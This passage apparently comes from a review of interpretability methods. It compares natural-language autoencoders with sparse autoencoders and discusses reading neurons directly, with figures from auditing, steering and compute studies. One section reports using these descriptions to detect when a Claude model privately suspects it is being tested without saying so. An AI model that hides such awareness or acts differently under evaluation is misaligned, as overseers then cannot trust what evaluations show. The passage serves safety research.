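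The comparison wasn't entirely equal, however. The NLA and the SAE were both trained on general text without the invented documents, but the NLA started as a copy of the model under investigation, so its weights contained some information about those documents. It might have needed little information from the activation to describe them. This might not matter to an investigator looking for leads, but it makes the result weaker evidence about what the activation contained.

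In this test, NLAs didn't significantly increase the number of biases that agents found. They also didn't help when agents could search only the pretraining data, where a simple search quickly found the documents. The output of an NLA for a later layer didn't mention reward models.

NLAs also helped researchers trace a problem in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or other languages. The NLA descriptions suggested that the model was fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian, even before the prompt gave any plausible clue. This led the researchers to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the response.

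#### False descriptions

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that NLA descriptions often contain made-up claims, and that further training didn't make these errors rarer. For a passage about Korean historical records, an NLA named a specific source that the passage never mentioned. Claims about general themes were more reliable than claims about specific details. Claims that reappeared in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were also more reliable.

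Readers can check what an NLA description claims about the text, but not what it claims about the model's beliefs. This matters because one of the main uses of NLAs is detecting whether a model suspects that it is being tested. On 10 of 16 evaluations, the descriptions suggested such suspicion in more than 5% of Claude Opus 4.6's transcripts, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned it. The rate for ordinary coding sessions was 4%. The rate of suspicion also rose and fell as expected when the researchers steered the model towards or away from it. But a transcript counted as showing suspicion if any of 50 sampled descriptions mentioned a test, so the percentages are useful only for comparison.

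Changing the description of an activation can change the model's behaviour. The researchers took the description of an activation from a rhyming task, replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" and made similar edits. They then steered the model with the difference between the reconstructions from the original and edited descriptions, which worked about half the time.

NLAs also take a lot of compute. For Gemma-3-27B, the second stage of training took 1.5 days on 16 H100 chips, or 576 chip-hours. Describing one activation takes hundreds of tokens, so describing the activation at every token is impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens.

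An NLA has no latents, so absorption, hedging and splitting can't occur in their usual form. One description can include both the word "short" and the fact that it starts with S. A description may still omit a concept with a weak signal, because its length is limited and the reward is higher for content that explains more variance. An SAE may likewise have no latent for such a concept. The verbaliser also samples its words at random, so the same activation can produce different descriptions, whereas a trained SAE always gives the same values.

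### Reading the neurons directly

SAEs became popular partly because individual neurons seemed impossible to interpret. Several researchers argued in 2026 that this belief was mistaken. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that circuits made of MLP neurons are as sparse as circuits made of SAE latents, but in the earlier result on Pythia-70M, circuits needed far more neurons than latents.

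Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, makes the broadest version of the argument in an October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that researchers misread the main evidence for superposition. Much of that evidence came from InceptionV1, an image-recognition network whose last layer had almost no neurons that people could interpret. When Cammarata retrained the network with newer architectural improvements but the same size and training data, 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret.

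Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller networks represented broader concepts. For example, a small network might have one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one might have a neuron for each kind. If networks used superposition to save space, the smaller ones should have combined more unrelated concepts instead.

For language models, the evidence is more preliminary. Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles" and estimates that about 90% of the poles in Qwen3-32B have one main function. Another 7% have two related functions, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. Functions that seem unrelated often have a common origin. For example, one neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain the sequence "iy".

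The 90% figure depends on what counts as a single function. A neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata acknowledges that the figure changes with the threshold for weak activations and treats it only as a rough guide.

More importantly for detecting a concept, a neuron that responds mainly to that concept may still not activate on many examples of it. The estimate is closer to precision than to recall.

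#### How many neurons a model needs

Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested how few neurons Qwen3.6-35B-A3B can use. This model sends each token through a few chosen groups of neurons called experts. Keeping only the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in those experts raised loss by just 2.9%.

A critic, inneratom-ai (2026), repeated this on 23 open models in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measuring how many neurons each model needed to keep its loss within the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has so many more neurons that it still needed about 20 times as many per token. Larger models are therefore sparser in relative terms, but explaining a prediction means reading more neurons.

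*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) questions the choice of text and argues that explanations of neurons should also predict what happens in unfamiliar situations, such as jailbreaks, nonsense text and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt. The living-room latent's failure in French shows why explanations should be tested on unfamiliar text.

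#### Which problems would remain

Neurons are part of the model, so using them directly avoids the problems that come from training an SAE. There is no SAE width to choose, no random seed beyond the model's own and no reconstruction error. There is also no sparsity penalty that could stop a parent concept's latent from firing when its child's latent fires.

The model's own neurons can have similar problems. Cammarata's car neurons become more specific as the network grows, much as latents split in wider SAEs. A concept may also have no neuron of its own. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represent related concepts. Someone studying the fact would have to group these neurons, as researchers do with latents.

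Labels can also mislead. In Llama-3.1-8B, Shone and Dunlap found a neuron that adds "John" in two unrelated contexts, text about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and text about who wrote the Gospel of John. Its automatic label, which describes the text that activates it, doesn't mention John. When they looked instead at what neurons add to the output, they found two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of cases.

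Neurons have worked better for steering than for detection. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons by what activates them and what they add to the output, without labelled examples or further training. These neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did. They detected harmful text better than keyword searches but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. SAE latents have also usually done worse than supervised probes.
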